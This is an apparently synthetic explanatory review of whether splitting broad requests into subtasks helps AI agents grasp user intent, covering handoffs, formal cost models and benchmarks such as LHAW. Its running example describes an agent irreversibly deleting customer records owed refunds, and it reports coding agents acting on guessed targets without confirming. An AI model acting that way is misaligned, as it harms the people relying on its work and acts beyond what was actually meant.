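# Splitting open-ended requests into narrow subtasks: does it help AI systems understand what was asked?

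## What happens to a request when it is split

Task decomposition means dividing a broad request to an AI system into several narrower subtasks. The system is usually an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a database or a web browser and reading the results before it picks its next action. Either a person or a model can divide the request. Developers split work to make it faster, cheaper and more accurate. Whether splitting also helps an agent understand what the person wanted is a separate question and harder to measure, because an agent can carry out every subtask well and still fail to meet the overall request.

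### A database clean-up in five steps

Suppose an operations manager at a retailer asks an agent to "clean up our customer database before the migration." The company switches to a new sales system in two weeks. She wants every customer the company still deals with to appear once in the new system, with working contact details. She wouldn't think to type that the finance team must still be able to pay the people it owes, that nobody should email customers about any of this, or that she wants the old data back if something goes wrong.

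A reasonable split of the job looks like this:

1. Merge duplicate customer records.
2. Put all phone numbers and postal addresses into one format.
3. Flag records that have no working email address.
4. Delete inactive customers, meaning those with no order in the past 24 months.
5. Export the result in the file format that the new system imports.

Step 4 is very clear. A competent agent can do it with one database query, and anyone can check the work by counting the remaining customers without a recent order. But suppose 6,000 of the 40,000 customers meet the definition, and the company still owes refunds to 85 of them, mostly because they returned goods after their card had expired and the payment bounced. The agent deleted the records that contained their addresses. The count is zero, so the check passes, and the finance team learns of the problem when the first of the 85 customers calls.

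Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) give a close parallel in *Implicit Intelligence*. A person who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not mean active projects or files that have no backup, but will rarely think to say so.

### Request, intent and two ways to fail

The request is what the person writes, and the intent is the outcome she wants, including the conditions she leaves unsaid. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, divides what a person wants more finely into immediate desires, which a model should read "neither too literally nor too liberally"; final goals, which are the reasons behind the request; and background desiderata, which are standards a person might not mention even when asked about her goals. The manager's immediate desire is tidy records, and her final goal is a working migration. The refunds are among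 the background desiderata, and an agent can't infer them from the words of her request alone.

Some requesters haven't decided what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) includes an invented example in which a manager asks a colleague to look into a client's account before Friday, rejects the resulting written risk analysis, and cannot say what would have been right. They settle on a short summary for a meeting after two more exchanges. The taxonomy separates this from ambiguous wording, where the speaker knows what she means and a better sentence would have conveyed it. The retailer's manager may never have decided what should happen to dormant accounts. If so, splitting her request cannot preserve her decision, though drawing up the subtasks may push her to make one.

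Misinterpretation is competent work towards something other than the intent, whereas an execution error is a mistake in carrying out a step that the agent understood correctly. For example, the agent would have made an execution error if it had sorted customers by the date they opened their account instead of the date of their last order. It would then have deleted people who bought something last week, and checking a few deleted records would have exposed the mistake. The same check would not reveal the loss of the 85 refunds, because every deleted record fits the instruction. More careful work on step 4 would not have prevented the loss either, because the misinterpretation happened earlier, when somebody turned "clean up" into "delete inactive customers".

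Errors of understanding and errors of execution are sometimes hard to separate. A splitter may understand the intent but divide the work badly, by leaving out a step or putting the steps in the wrong order. This is an execution error by the splitter, but it leads the workers downstream to do competent work towards the wrong end. Anyone who labels failures has to decide how to classify such cases. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, has one label for a user's underspecified intent and another for a plan that does not fit the intent, and its annotators can apply both to a single run.

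### Context, and what crosses a handoff

A model's context is the text it receives as input: its instructions, the history of the exchange, and the output of its tools. The model's only other source of information is its training.

An instruction is underspecified when it lacks information needed to meet the intent. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the missing information into four kinds, and the database request lacks some of each. It leaves open what counts as clean (the goal), which records nobody may delete (a constraint), which copy of the database is the live one (an input), and what the new system expects to find (background knowledge, labeled "context" in the paper). *LHAW* distinguishes underspecification from semantic ambiguity, where a request has several readings and each leads to a complete answer. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats ambiguous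 and missing information as two forms of underspecification, so two studies that use the word may be measuring different problems.

Whether an instruction is underspecified depends on who reads it and what information they already have. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) includes this in its definition, under which the same query may be underspecified in one context and well specified in another. Splitting a request can therefore make an instruction underspecified without changing its wording, if it passes the instruction to an agent that lacks the original context. Suppose the manager pasted the finance team's list of open refunds into the conversation earlier. An agent with that list in its context has a fair chance of interpreting "delete inactive customers" sensibly, but the same instruction is underspecified for an agent that has never seen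 the list.

This matters most when several agents share the work. An orchestrator agent divides the request, assigns the subtasks and combines the results. A subagent works on one subtask in its own context. A handoff is the point where one agent or step passes work and information to the next.

Developers can choose how much information to pass along with a subtask, and the defaults differ. In Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers, a subagent normally starts without the parent agent's conversation. The parent passes it only a prompt for the subtask and gets back only its final message. The subagent normally also loads the project's file of standing instructions, so it would receive a rule such as "never delete a customer with an open balance" if somebody had written it there. The developer can also allow a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation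 so far. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes an intermediate design in which each worker receives the original task along with its own subtask.

OpenAI's default is the opposite. When a specialist agent takes over a conversation, OpenAI's software shows it the entire conversation so far unless the developer sets a filter. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word "handoff" only for this case, and uses "agents as tools" when a manager agent consults a specialist and stays responsible for the reply. Both patterns involve a handoff in the broader sense defined above.

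### Three arrangements

Researchers use "decomposition" for arrangements that put the splitter and the worker in quite different positions.

| Arrangement | Who interprets the request | What the worker has before it at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A person feeds steps to one assistant | The person | Her earlier steps and the assistant's replies |
| One agent plans and does its own steps | The agent | The original request, its plan, and the output of steps 1 to 3 |
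| An orchestrator gives steps to subagents | The orchestrator | The prompt for step 4, plus whatever the design copies across |

When the manager feeds the assistant the steps herself, the only person who knows the intent splits the request. She can still forget the refunds, and the assistant may be unable to remind her, because she may never have typed the word "migration". A single agent that plans for itself has to infer her intent, but her request stays in its context throughout. Handling a request in one continuous record like this is end-to-end execution, even if the agent writes a plan first. With an orchestrator, one model infers her intent and other models act on that inference, often without seeing her original request.

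Evidence about one arrangement doesn't necessarily apply to another. An experiment that gives an assistant its instructions over ten messages tests how well it revises its interpretation within a conversation, and doesn't involve a subagent. Prompting a model to plan before acting involves no loss of context. In prompt chaining, a hybrid, a developer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, without seeing the request, and each model call works on the output of the previous one.

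### Why splitting might help

Much of the case for splitting a request is that it gives a model less to attend to at once. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends prompt chaining for tasks that divide cleanly, because making each call easier improves accuracy, though the whole task takes longer. It adds that models generally do better when a separate call handles each consideration. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) sets out a related argument for subagents: material that one subtask needs stays out of the context of the next, so no single context grows very long. For example, an agent reformatting 40,000 phone numbers doesn't need a log of merged duplicates. *SemaClaw* (2026) applies this argument to the orchestrator, which receives the results of subtasks without the work that produced them and so has room in its context to keep track of the overall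 job.

Splitting a request into steps also lets people check the work between them. If step 1 merged two different John Smiths into one customer, the manager can find the mistake before step 4 deletes anything. But a test based on a subtask can show only that the agent did that subtask, which is why the count of inactive customers showed no problem.

The argument most relevant to understanding is that planning forces decisions about unclear terms. Nobody can write step 4 without deciding what "inactive" means, so that is a natural moment to ask the requester a clarifying question. "Do you want to keep anyone who hasn't ordered in two years?" might well have brought up the refunds. But this helps only if the planner asks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that manage software systems, found that when an instruction left the target unclear, the agents tended to pick a plausible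 object and act on it without confirming. The logs showed no weakness in tool use, so these cases are misinterpretations in the sense above. A planner can also fill a gap without asking and pass its guess on as a clear instruction.

### Why it might not

Splitting cannot come before understanding, because the splitter has to decide what the request means in order to know what its parts are. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the sequence out formally. Let $g$ be the goal as the user gives it and $b_t$ the agent's picture of the situation at step $t$. The agent infers an intention $I$, divides it into sub-intentions $I_t$, and turns each of those into a plan $p_t$:

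$$I = \text{Understand}(b_0, g)$$
$$\{I_t\} = \text{Decompose}(b_0, I)$$
$$p_t = \text{Plan}(b_t, I_t)$$

The user's words, $g$, enter only the first line. If the agent gets $I$ wrong there, it can carry out every later step correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. Whether the error can still be corrected depends on $b_t$. A single agent still has the original request in its context at step 4 and could in principle go back to it. For a subagent with a fresh context, $b_t$ holds whatever the orchestrator passed on, which comes from $I$. *Lost in Delegation* describes an orchestrator that mistook a book's title for a film's and sent another agent to find the film's release year, an error the second agent could not have fixed by being better at looking up films.

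A second difficulty is that some conditions apply to more than one step. "Don't lose track of anyone we owe money to" applies most obviously to step 4, but also to steps 1 and 5. When step 1 merges two records for one person, it may keep the newer one and lose a refund recorded in the older one. The export in step 5 may leave out refunds if the new system's import format has no field for them. The order of the steps matters too. If the deletion runs before the merge, a customer who orders regularly under a second record can lose the old record that holds her refund. A splitter that writes one self-contained instruction per step has to find every step the condition applies to and repeat it in each instruction.

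The third problem is that the worker may see only its own instruction and not the purpose behind it. The table in step 4 may well have a column for outstanding credit. An agent that knows the company is moving its live customers to a new system has some reason to stop at a row with €140 in that column. An agent told only to delete customers without a recent order has no such reason, and the instruction isn't suspicious, since companies do this routinely. Under *Claude's Constitution*, an orchestrator acts as operator or user for its subagents, so a subagent that serves its requester faithfully is serving the orchestrator's interpretation of the manager's request.

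The obvious remedy is to send the purpose along with the subtask, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes "clarity of intent" in its definition of delegation. But each addition to the prompt gives the subagent more to attend to, and a subagent that receives the entire conversation loses much of the benefit of a short context, which was the reason for splitting. So the disagreement is largely about how much a long context harms a model, how much a handoff with little context harms it, and whether a few sentences about the purpose can avoid most of both harms.

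### What different kinds of evidence can show

A formal model can establish when splitting helps, given assumptions about how often steps fail and how much is lost at each handoff, but not whether real agents meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments can identify causes by holding a task fixed and changing one thing, such as the information in the instruction or the number of agents. However, the experimenter has normally written the intent down beforehand, which real requesters seldom do. Records of failed runs show where things went wrong in practice, but they can't show that splitting caused the failures without matching runs in which one agent did the whole job. Builders' reports come from work with real users who have real purposes, though they usually lack a comparison group and the builders sometimes have a product to sell. Research on people who divide work among themselves covers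 intents that somebody actually held, but it is unclear how far findings about colleagues apply to language models.

Most of this work measures task success, which is different from matching the intent. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter criticize the usual benchmarks for putting the full definition of success into the task description, so that an agent succeeds by following the description exactly. The agent that deleted the 85 customers would pass such a benchmark.

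Some newer benchmarks do better. *π-Bench* (2026) attaches "hidden intents" to each short opening request. These are constraints, preferences and later uses of the work that should shape what the agent does. Huang and colleagues score completion separately from compliance with the task's constraints, including ones the agent never saw, and count a run as a success only if it passes both. The retailer's agent would score well on completion and fail on compliance. Task success can also understate how well an agent understood the request. Under their scheme, an agent that stops before step 4 to ask about refunds, and gets no reply, has not completed the task, though it may have understood the manager better than one that finished.

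## Formal models of when splitting pays

The most general argument against splitting doesn't depend on facts about language models. If a subagent works from a summary, an agent with the full record could write the same summary, ignore the rest, and act exactly as the subagent would. An agent that makes the best possible use of the record therefore does at least as well as the subagent. Two groups of researchers published proofs along these lines in spring 2026. The proofs are short and hard to dispute, but they don't show how far a real model falls short of this ideal agent.

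### The full record against the summary

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the argument in terms of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in a single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that agents in a multi-agent system pass to each other. The agents write $M$ from $C$, so $M$ can hold nothing about $Y$ that $C$ lacks. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

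$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It follows that the lowest error rate anyone could reach from $C$ is no higher than the lowest anyone could reach from $M$.

In the database clean-up, $Y$ is the result the manager wants, $C$ is her whole conversation with the orchestrator, and $M$ is the prompt for step 4. The prompt can't contain more information about her intent than the conversation does, but the conversation may not contain much either. If she never mentioned refunds, the inequality still holds, and an agent with the full record may well delete the same 85 customers.

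*PACE* (2026), a paper on how multi-agent systems should allocate computing power, lists two conditions for applying this bound to real systems. Both arrangements must get the same total number of reasoning tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), and the single agent's reasoning must not get worse as its context grows. The first condition matters because multi-agent systems usually write more text, and up to a point more reasoning produces better answers in either arrangement. Tran and Kiela call the second condition "perfect context utilization".

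In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) use decision theory to reach the same conclusion. They compare a network of agents with one ideal decision maker who sees every outside signal that reaches the network. The network's expected loss is at least as high as the ideal decision maker's, however the agents divide the work and pass messages.

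They also calculate the loss from a bad message. Suppose the sender knows $H$ and passes on $M$, and the receiver has to state a probability for each possible answer. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes a low probability on the true answer, the loss from the handoff is $I(Y;H \mid M)$, or how much more someone who had read the message could learn about the answer $Y$ from the sender's record. Even a short message has zero loss if it keeps everything relevant. Along a chain of agents the losses add up, and none of them can be negative, so a later agent can't recover what an earlier message dropped. A long chain of good messages can still lose less than one bad handoff.

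An agent that only rereads its own notes can't improve on the best decision those notes allow. It can do better by getting new information from outside, such as a test result, an external source, or the requester's answer to a clarifying question.

### Experiments with relays and fixed budgets

Ao and colleagues tested their result with 200 four-option exam questions and gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Working alone, the model got 90.7% right. They also set up relays in which only the first agent saw the question, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, compared with 25% for guessing.

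This was a harsh test. The first agent in the three-agent relay had instructions to analyze the question in a few paragraphs and not to answer it. Those instructions didn't include copying out the four options, although the last agent had to choose a letter. The drop shows how much damage a careless handoff can do, but it is probably a poor guide to the usual loss.

The format of the message also mattered a lot. On 50 of the questions, three-agent relays scored 58.1% when they passed prose and 75.2% when they passed four probabilities, one for each option. An agent that writes down those probabilities has more or less answered the question already. A later version of the paper finds that letting a coordinator reopen the source records before it finishes a plan improves decisions, even when the agents already make the best use of the reports they receive.

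An agent may score low after a handoff because the message left out information or because the agent failed to select or use evidence it received. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates these causes by auditing the messages and running control trials in which an agent gets all the information. If the agent still fails in those trials, a better summary wouldn't have helped.

Tran and Kiela ran a fairer comparison, testing four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions that require chaining several facts together, drawn from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They capped each system's reasoning at levels from 100 to 10,000 tokens, which the multi-agent systems had to share among their members. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every cap except the lowest, where the models barely reasoned.

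On average across all models and both collections, Tran and Kiela's single agent got 42.6% right at the 10,000-token cap. Two of the five multi-agent designs divided the question into parts. The one that worked through the parts in sequence scored 38.7%, and the one that worked on them in parallel scored 39.9%. The other three designs gave every worker the whole question and scored between 42.0% and 42.3%. So with enough reasoning, the penalty seems to come more from dividing the question than from using several agents. Tran and Kiela didn't test this contrast directly, though, and many of the individual differences are within statistical error.

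Tran and Kiela also looked at how the systems went wrong. They tested 1,175 MuSiQue questions using Gemini 2.5 Flash with a cap of 1,000 tokens. Only the single agent was right in 124 cases, and only the sequential chain was right in 72. In the 124 cases, the chain considered about ten people, places and other entities on average, compared with about six for the single agent, and the correct answer usually did not appear in the chain's reasoning. Tran and Kiela describe this as drift away from the constraints in the question. In the 72 cases, the single agent explored too little.

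One variant of the single agent had instructions to identify ambiguities, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. These instructions were meant to make the Gemini models reason at greater length. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MuSiQue from 33.4% to 36.9% but lowered Qwen3's from 27.1% to 23.9%. MuSiQue questions each have one short correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended requests, but it doesn't suggest that thinking about interpretations always helps.

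Finally, Tran and Kiela weakened the premise of their theorem by damaging the text that Qwen3 worked from. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential chain, but at 70% the chain did better. Deleting tokens produced no lasting reversal, and when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Of the four kinds of damage, these added sentences are probably the closest to what builds up in an agent's context during a long job.

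The theorem allows for this reversal because it compares $M$ with an undamaged $C$. It guarantees nothing when the agent can only partly use $C$. But Tran and Kiela set the amount of damage themselves, whereas in practice an agent's context fills up with its own work. A developer can't use their results to work out how long a job has to be before splitting it helps.

### The attention tax and the handoff tax

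Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a job as a chain of steps, each one a call to a language model, and calculate the chance that every step succeeds. In their model, splitting the job helps by giving each agent a shorter context and hurts by making it start from a summary. Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose plausible numbers for the example and didn't measure them.

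| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative ledger |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | Steps in the job | Varies |
| $t$ | Position of a step, from 1 to $L$ | Varies |
| $c_0$ | Length of the task statement, in tokens | 1,000 |
| $k$ | Tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| $s$ | Length of the summary at a handoff, in tokens | 300 |
| $c$ | Tokens in the agent's context at a given step | Varies |
| $\varepsilon(c)$ | Chance that a step fails with $c$ tokens in context | About 1% for a fresh agent |
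| $g(c)$ | Log-loss of a step, $-\log(1-\varepsilon(c))$ | $0.002 + 0.000005c$ |
| $g_0$ | Log-loss at zero context, if $g$ is a straight line | 0.002 |
| $\lambda$ | Rise in $g$ for each extra token, if $g$ is a straight line | 0.000005 |
| $a_t$ | Attention tax at step $t$ | Grows with $t$ |
| $h$ | Handoff tax | 0.02 |
| $m$ | Steps that each agent does before handing off | 1 at first |

Using log-loss makes the arithmetic easier because, if steps fail independently, their chances of success multiply and their log-losses add. At small values, log-loss is almost equal to the failure rate, so a log-loss of 0.02 means a failure chance of about 2%. Log-loss is measured in nats here because it uses the natural logarithm.

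A single agent carries its whole history along, so at step $t$ its context holds $c_0 + kt$ tokens, and its log-loss for the job is

$$G_{\text{single}}(L) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0 + kt)$$

Now give every step to a new agent. Each agent after the first has the task statement, a summary and the material for its own step, which comes to $c_0 + s + k$ tokens however late in the job it starts. The attention tax is the extra log-loss that the single agent suffers at step $t$ compared with such a fresh agent:

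$$a_t = g(c_0 + kt) - g(c_0 + s + k)$$

The handoff tax $h$ is the extra log-loss from starting with a summary, excluding the benefit of the shorter context. To measure it, a researcher runs the same steps once from the full history and once from the summary, then compares the failures. The raw comparison understates $h$ because the agent with the summary also benefits from working with less text. Anchan and Sen therefore add back the advantage that $g$ predicts from length alone. They assume that $h$ is never negative and is the same at every handoff.

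With one step per agent there are $L-1$ handoffs, so the total advantage of splitting is

$$D(L) = \sum_{t=2}^{L} a_t - (L-1)h$$

If context length doesn't affect accuracy, $g$ is flat, every $a_t$ is zero, and $D(L)$ is $-(L-1)h$. Splitting then doesn't help at any length, even when each agent does several steps. Simple addition thus gives the same conclusion that Tran and Kiela reach under their premise. The result matches Ao and colleagues' less closely, because their loss describes an ideal decision maker, while $h$ describes whatever model is actually running.

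If accuracy does fall as the context grows, the attention tax rises from step to step while the handoff tax stays the same. One-step agents eventually win as long as the attention tax at some point exceeds $h$. When $g$ is a straight line, $g(c) = g_0 + \lambda c$, the attention tax is $\lambda(k(t-1)-s)$, and adding it up gives

$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right)$$

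This is positive once $L$ exceeds $2(h+\lambda s)/(\lambda k)$. The crossover, the shortest job for which one-step agents do better, is the next whole number:

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

(The minimum is 2, because a one-step job has no handoff.)

For the ledger, $\lambda k$ is 0.002 and $\lambda s$ is 0.0015, so the fraction is $2 \times 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5$ and the crossover is at 22 transactions. The attention tax overtakes the handoff tax at step 12. But over the first eleven steps, handoffs add more risk of error than splitting removes, and the split system needs another ten steps to make up the difference. At 22 transactions, both arrangements finish the ledger without an error about 52% of the time.

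Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. Longer chunks mean fewer handoffs, while each agent's context grows a little more before it stops. For long jobs the best balance is a chunk of about

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

steps, which for the ledger is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The difference is large. With these parameters, a chain of one-step agents gets through 100 transactions without an error about 5% of the time, and a chain of five-step agents about 16%. A single agent almost never does. Larger chunks also bring the crossover forward: with five transactions per agent, splitting is already slightly ahead on a ledger of ten, at 85% against 84%. So the figure of 22 applies only to the most extreme form of splitting.

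The model also applies to a single agent. If the agent replaces its history with a summary partway through, it gets the same relief from the attention tax and incurs the same handoff tax, $h$. The size of the handoff tax also depends on the task. One experiment split a puzzle into a million steps and passed on its complete state each time, which keeps $h$ close to zero in this model. Anchan and Sen contrast this with an expert-designed split of work on long price tables, whose result they explain by a large attention tax.

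The model also helps decide whether to send the purpose along with a subtask. Each token added to a summary raises the log-loss of every later step by $\lambda$, so a longer summary is worthwhile as long as the next token reduces the handoff tax by more than that. With the ledger's slope, a 40-token sentence about why the company is cleaning its database would add 0.0002 to the log-loss of a step, so it would be worth including if it prevented one failure in 5,000. Even if the real slope were many times steeper, a sentence or two about the purpose would be easy to justify, provided the agent that writes the summary knows the purpose.

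### Measuring the two taxes

Anchan and Sen measured the effect of context length in a pilot with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning. They gave it 100 arithmetic word problems, twice each, at five context lengths from about 100 to 63,000 tokens. The extra text was irrelevant prose without digits. The prompt began with an instruction to finish with a line giving the answer in a fixed format.

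| Tokens in context | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

Arithmetic accuracy stayed within about four percentage points, but the model increasingly left out the answer line. At the longest setting, 51 of 200 responses omitted it, though 47 of those had the right number. The model therefore has no attention tax when measured by arithmetic, in which case splitting can only hurt, but a large one when measured by compliance with the instruction.

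This weakens the argument that a single agent can go back to the original request. By step 4 of the database clean-up, the manager's message may be tens of thousands of tokens back. If she wrote "don't lose anyone we owe money to" at the start, the pilot suggests an agent could stop applying that condition while still writing correct database queries. Anchan and Sen predict that repeating an instruction next to the question would flatten the curve, but they didn't test this. A format rule is also much simpler than a condition about refunds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

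The second experiment tested the formal model on actual ledgers, again with gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions refer back to earlier ones. For example, a release returns money that an earlier hold set aside, but gives only the hold's ID, so the agent has to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. The single agent worked through each ledger in one conversation. In the split system, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note for the next agent.

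Context length mattered far more here than in the pilot. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was above 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen took a separate set of 100 ledgers and had the model continue from the thirteenth transaction with either the full history or a note. It failed on 5.2% of steps with the full history and on 2.0% with a note of the usual length. After correcting for context length and making a small allowance for notes with the wrong balance, they put the handoff tax at 0.036 nats.

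From these measurements they calculated a crossover at depth 10 (a ledger of ten transactions) and predicted how often each system would succeed at depths 20, 50 and 100. They then compared the predictions with runs of both systems on the same 100 ledgers at each depth.

| Depth | Single agent: predicted | Single agent: observed | Split: predicted | Split: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
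| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Success in this table means that every step except percentage fees was right and every note carried the balance forward unchanged. The split system also got the final balance right more often: 64% against 49% at depth 20, 18% against 4% at depth 50, and 10% against 0% at depth 100.

The model picked the winner each time and came within nine percentage points of every observed rate. That is good for such a simple model, but the evidence comes from one small language model and one kind of task. The 95% interval for the handoff tax runs from −0.10 to 0.18 nats, so the data can't rule out a tax of zero or one five times the estimate. The interval for the crossover runs from 6 to 27 transactions. Anchan and Sen ran no ledger shorter than 20, so they never saw the single agent win, which it should do on a short enough job. They settled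 the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. The split system also wrote about twice as much text at depth 20, because its notes came on top of the budget for its steps, though the totals were nearly equal at depth 100.

Whoever wrote the instructions for the notes knew exactly what later agents would need, an advantage that real handoffs often lack. Transactions in this task refer back at most twelve steps, and the instructions asked for the balance, every open hold, and the numbers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. The retailer's orchestrator had no template with a line for unpaid refunds. A summary writer who has to guess what will matter later may face a much higher handoff tax, but we can't tell from this experiment how much higher.

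Percentage fees show how an error carries over from one agent to the next. Anchan and Sen left fees out of the main calculation because a fee depends on the current balance, so a wrong balance makes even a correctly calculated fee wrong. In the split system, fee steps failed 7% of the time in the first ten transactions and 72% of the time after the fiftieth, although later agents did not have longer contexts. When the incoming balance was right, later fee steps failed in only 3 of 55 cases. The later agents were calculating correctly from a wrong balance, and a fresh context did not prevent the resulting errors.

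### When the splitter misreads the request

A misreading of the request spreads in the same way, but it happens before the first step, and Anchan and Sen's model has no term for it. In the model, a job succeeds if every step succeeds. All five steps of the database clean-up did, yet the finance team still lost 85 addresses. The researchers in the experiments above couldn't observe this kind of failure either, because they knew the right answer and stated the question fully.

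The simplest repair is to multiply the chance of success by $r$, the chance that the system reads the request correctly:

$$\text{success} = r \times e^{-G}$$

Here $G$ is the total log-loss of the arrangement used. If both arrangements misread the request equally often, $r$ cancels out of the comparison and the crossover does not move. But improving the steps or the handoffs cannot raise success above $r$.

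The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system reads a request correctly with probability 0.70, and the job has ten steps. A single agent gets each step right with probability 0.95. Splitting the job raises this to 0.98 but adds nine handoffs, each of which preserves what the next agent needs with probability 0.97. Suppose also that asking a clarifying question at the start raises the probability of a correct reading to 0.90.

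| Arrangement | Request read correctly | All ten steps right | All nine handoffs intact | Job meets the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.70 | 0.60 | No handoffs | 0.42 |
| Split | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Whole, after a question | 0.90 | 0.60 | No handoffs | 0.54 |
| Split, after a question | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Splitting raises the probability of success by less than two percentage points, while asking the question raises it by about twelve. To match that gain without asking the question, the split system would have to cut its failure rate at each handoff from 3% to about 0.7%. If the failure rate were 4% instead, the split system's probability of success without the question would fall to 0.40, below the single agent's.

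The example gives both arrangements the same $r$, but either may have the higher one. If a single agent reread the request partway through and corrected one misreading in ten, its $r$ would rise to 0.73 and it would match the split system. If drawing up the subtasks instead prompted a question that the single agent would not have asked, the split system could reach 0.56 while the single agent stayed at 0.42, and nearly all of the difference would come from the question.

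## Experiments that leave information out of an instruction

Whether an agent reads a request correctly depends partly on what the request contains. Researchers can test this by removing part of a complete instruction and seeing what agents do with the rest. None of the experiments below divides a job between agents, but an orchestrator can also leave a condition out of a subtask. The worker then has the same problem as the agents in these experiments, because its short instruction looks complete but may not be.

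### How LHAW removes information

Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built *LHAW* from three existing collections of tasks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

A language model picked out the removable pieces of each instruction. For each piece, it rated how much damage a wrong guess would do and how easily an agent could work out the right value. It then removed one or two pieces, favoring those that mattered and were hard to guess. In one payroll task, the agent was originally asked to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates to calculate each employee's total earnings. The altered version still named both files and the columns of the finished spreadsheet, but it left out the goal, which was to calculate the earnings. Other alterations removed a constraint,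 an input or background context.

The researchers tried three ways of removing information from an instruction. If a spreadsheet task specified sky blue header cells, they could delete the color, replace it with a vague phrase ("a specific shade of blue"), or replace it with a generic one ("an appropriate color"). The final benchmark uses only deletion.

Pu and colleagues then ran agents several times on each altered instruction and sorted the instructions by the results. An instruction is outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but they ended in different states, and benign if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. The final set has 285 instructions, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

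### What agents lose, and what asking recovers

The scores below are pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The fourth column gives scores for runs in which the agent could ask a simulated user questions.

| Tasks and model | Full instruction | Piece missing | Missing, but agent can ask | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
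| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5's fall from 100% to 47% is a poor estimate of how much an ordinary omission lowers the success rate. The starting figure is 100% because the researchers kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all solved within three attempts. They also made half of the altered instructions outcome-critical. The breakdown by class is more useful. On the outcome-critical instructions, Opus 4.5 solved 14% without asking and 70% when it could ask. On the benign ones, it solved 90% without help.

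The losses on SWE-Bench Pro were smaller, partly because only 31 of its 100 altered instructions were outcome-critical. An agent repairing code can also read the surrounding program, which probably fills some gaps. The models differed a lot in how they used the chance to ask. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of trials and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points. (GPT-5.2's 91% doesn't really beat its 88% baseline, because the baseline covers 75 original tasks and the other figure covers 100 altered versions of them.)

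The most important kind of information varied by benchmark. On MCP-Atlas, the five models succeeded 31% to 37% of the time when a constraint was removed. In TheAgentCompany, missing constraints did the least harm of the three kinds tested. On SWE-Bench Pro, missing goals did the most harm, with success rates of 57% to 64%. Missing context did little harm on MCP-Atlas, but the percentages suggest only about a dozen cases. These results don't support a general rule about what is safe to leave out when dividing a request.

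The conditions also favored asking. Pu and colleagues told the agents that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for it. The simulated user was a language model with the complete original instruction in its context, so every question about the missing information had an answer. Asking is harder when the user doesn't have an answer yet, as with a manager who has never decided what to do with dormant accounts.

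### A clear instruction for the wrong job

Removing part of an instruction sometimes leaves a different instruction that is also clear. *LHAW* gives the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34, which becomes a request to find all users when the age range is removed. An agent can carry out the shortened request without mistakes and still produce the wrong result.

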